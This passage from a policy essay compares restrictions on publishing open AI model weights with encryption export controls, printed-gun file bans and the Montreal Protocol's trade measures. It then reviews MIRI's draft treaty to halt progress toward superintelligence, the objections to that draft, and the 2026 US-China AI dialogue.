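times as many possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit Netscape message in about eight days using idle computers. Many Americans used the weak version too, because it was easier to download.

Someone determined to encrypt email could therefore get PGP from 1991 onward, while people who relied on their browser's built-in encryption often had weak protection until about 2000. A ban on hosting open-weight models could similarly restrict casual users more than determined ones. The encryption controls were still weakening security in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick some modern browsers and web servers into using the old export-strength keys.

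AI weights are harder to replace than encryption programs. A skilled programmer abroad could write strong encryption from published research, and by 1999 a survey had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. Rebuilding a leading model from a research paper takes thousands of chips. Stopping publication could therefore delay the spread of a model longer than it delayed the spread of encryption, unless another developer is about to publish a similar model.

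The court rulings may not protect weights either. Programmers read and discuss source code, but nobody reads the billions of numbers in a model file. A judge could decide that weights, like some other software, aren't expression, or that publishing them is part of scientific communication.

### Defense Distributed and the Liberator

On 5 May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that people could make with a 3-D printer. According to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, the State Department wrote to Wilson three days later and demanded that he remove the files, along with those for nine other gun components. The department argued that publishing them violated arms export law.

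Wilson removed the files from the group's website, but Smithsonian Magazine reports that he thought removing all the data from public access might be "an impossible standard". People had downloaded the designs more than 100,000 times in two days, by the group's count. Many used Mega, a file host in New Zealand, and the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay also had copies, according to Popular Science (2013). The department's letter bound the publisher but not these two sites.

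The legal dispute lasted much longer. Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and the next year an appeals court refused to suspend the restrictions. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let the group publish, but several states got a court order against the release. After another appeals ruling in 2021, control of most gun files passed to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post ready-to-print files openly online. Throughout these years, people could find the Liberator's files elsewhere.

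### Controlling the gun instead of the file

Many countries ban unlicensed possession of printed guns, whether or not they restrict the files used to make them. In 2014 a Japanese court sentenced a man to two years in prison for making printed guns at home, and in 2019 a British court convicted a student who had made one. Police can enforce such laws without tracing downloads, because a gun is a physical object they can find in a search. The gun also needs ammunition, which governments can control separately.

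Possession laws don't stop everyone. A man who killed two people in the German city of Halle in 2019 carried homemade guns, some with printed parts, and several of his weapons malfunctioned. In 2020 designers released files for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that people can build without buying parts regulated in Europe. Police have since recovered FGC-9s or their components in countries including Britain and Spain. There appears to be no complete international count, and police recoveries understate the total. Printed-gun designs have improved greatly since the Liberator, which had to be reloaded after every shot. Other people can also improve an AI model after its developer publishes it.

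Possession laws are less useful against AI because a gun has to be near its victim, while a hacker can use a model to attack someone in another country. A gun is also easier to find than a model file on an encrypted disk. The closest equivalent to ammunition is whatever an offender needs besides the model. A government can restrict the materials and equipment that someone using a model to plan a biological weapon would still need, but someone making a sexual deepfake may need only a photograph and a computer.

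Printed guns are also worse than factory-made ones, so criminals who can buy an ordinary gun have little use for the files. Open-weight models are closer substitutes for closed models, as the hacking tests showed.

### How the Montreal Protocol brought countries in

CFCs are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. They damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol limited how much of them its members could make and consume, and members tightened the limits over time. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They later banned imports of products such as refrigerators that contained CFCs. Non-members that could show they met the limits were exempt from these trade bans.

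Without these rules, a German company could have moved its CFC factory to a country outside the treaty and kept its German customers. The rules meant that such a factory could sell only to non-members. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* argues that the trade ban removed the main cause of leakage, which was non-members' competitive advantage.

The ban also put more pressure on the remaining countries each time another one joined. In an invented example, a country gains 10 units a year by staying outside the treaty but loses 0.2 units of trade for every member. With *m* members, joining is worthwhile when

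0.2*m* > 10,

or when the treaty has more than 50 members. At 20 members the country loses only 4 units by staying out, but at 100 it loses 20. The economist Scott Barrett uses this kind of tipping point to explain how a trade ban can make a treaty nearly universal. Its early members need another reason to join, since a ban by a few small countries hurts them more than it hurts outsiders.

Members also paid much of the cost of phasing out CFCs in poorer countries and gave those countries ten extra years. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that Barrett thinks climate negotiators can learn from the treaty's combination of strict limits and trade restrictions. But the trade ban was only one reason the treaty succeeded. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes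 to sell instead.

### How scientists traced CFC-11

Countries were supposed to have stopped nearly all production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, by 2010. Scientists can check this because the gas mixes through the atmosphere and disappears at a roughly known rate. If *C* is the amount in the air, *τ* is the average time a molecule stays there and Δ*C* is the yearly change, emissions are

*E* = Δ*C* + *C*/*τ*.

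If a chemical has an atmospheric lifetime of 50 years and the atmosphere contains 5,000 units of it, 100 units break down each year. If the total falls by only 40, somebody must have released 60.

In 2018 scientists reported that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Some emissions come from old foam, but the increase suggested new production. Differences in CFC-11 levels between the hemispheres pointed to a source in the north, and other pollutants in the same air pointed to eastern Asia. An environmental group then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies said they used CFC-11.

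Scientists combined readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind and traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

### Chips as trade and data centres as smoke

The closest AI equivalent to the Montreal trade ban is withholding chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced AI chips. The restriction could persuade a country to join if it wants to build data centres and can't make the chips itself. China has more alternatives, because Huawei makes chips and Chinese developers already have models to publish.

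Members could also refuse to buy AI services from non-members. Like the Brussels effect, this would put little pressure on a developer that gives away its weights and sells nothing.

Governments can easily detect public releases, since anyone can see a model on Hugging Face. They can sometimes trace the hardware too. Researchers have found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, for example. Secret training is harder to detect, although large data centres use a lot of power and give off heat. Running a downloaded model at home, unlike emitting ozone-depleting chemicals, leaves nothing in the atmosphere for inspectors to sample.

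Acting quickly also matters more for AI. Scientists published their evidence about CFC-11 roughly six years after emissions began to rise, and closing the illegal factories could still limit the damage. But deleting a dangerous model's original file six years after its release would achieve almost nothing.

### The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, believes that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, threatens human survival. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition of countries that joined, and each could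 veto its decisions.

The draft limits training by the number of computing operations. The table also shows how long each number of operations would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster that owners could keep outside monitored facilities.

| Training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Up to about 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve | About 7 days to 2 years |
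| More than 10^24 operations | Prohibited | More than 2 years |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited | More than about 73 days |

The limit of 10^24 operations is low by current standards, since even DeepSeek's R1 exceeded it. The draft would also prohibit some research, including work on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. Members could not publish, fund or teach this research.

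The draft has no separate ban on publishing weights. Scher and colleagues expect to prevent dangerous releases by preventing the training, and they concede that governments can't stop people from using weights that are already public. They hope to prevent large modifications of those models, but smaller ones would remain legal. Fine-tuning R1 on 300 million tokens, the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*, would take about 6.7 × 10^19 operations, less than 1% of the monitoring threshold.

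The treaty is also not suited to preventing sexual deepfakes. Training the first public version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, or at most 1.7 × 10^23 operations. New image generators of that size would need approval but would fall well below the prohibited level, and existing ones would keep working.

### How the draft treats non-members

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China also paused, but the pause wasn't enforced elsewhere, another developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore propose both incentives to join and measures against countries that refuse.

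Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. Other advanced chips would need authorisation. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although the draft's commentary suggests that members could end this too. As with the Montreal Protocol, a country would gain access to a valuable market by joining.

The draft would allow much more than trade restrictions if there is credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence. After sanctions and other pressure, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. These measures could be used against members, non-members and countries that had left. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

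### Objections to the draft

The most immediate obstacle to such a treaty is that the leading governments don't want one. Scher and colleagues accept this and suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between the United States and China. It finds that both could benefit from lower costs and less risk of catastrophe, but that each would still have an incentive to advance secretly after signing. Under the paper's assumptions, a government that catches the other cheating in time restarts its own development, so inspection could end the pause.

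Better training methods would also weaken the limits. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years at the slower rate, or in just over a year at the faster one. This is why the draft restricts research, but inspectors would have to find out what thousands of researchers were working on. Critics can reasonably object that this threatens scientific freedom and gives governments new powers of surveillance. Scher and colleagues reply that letting a few people control superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

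Existing models are another weakness. Barnett, who also helped write the draft, points out that a government can't prove it has deleted every copy of a trained model. Because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, inspectors would have to monitor many more places. A treaty signed after the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would therefore be much less effective than one signed before.

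Military threats may not persuade a non-member with nuclear weapons, and carrying them out could start a war. The draft's commentary argues that clear warnings would make strikes less likely to be needed. But it acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A non-member that catches up could also give members a reason to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. Under the MIRI draft, which requires 12 months' notice, a member might remain bound for eight months after a rival's data centre opened. A shorter notice period would protect that member but give the others less time to respond if it was leaving to build superintelligence itself.

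### Where US-China talks stand

The US and Chinese governments are discussing much smaller steps. They agreed to start a dialogue on AI after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

After a second summit in September, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a November round and for a channel to report AI incidents (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to notify each other of incidents but not to reach a comprehensive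 agreement on AI. One noted that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents.

On 11 November *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the planned November round took place. Neither government has announced a limit on training or on publishing weights, even though a published model is available to the non-state actors Bessent mentioned in May.
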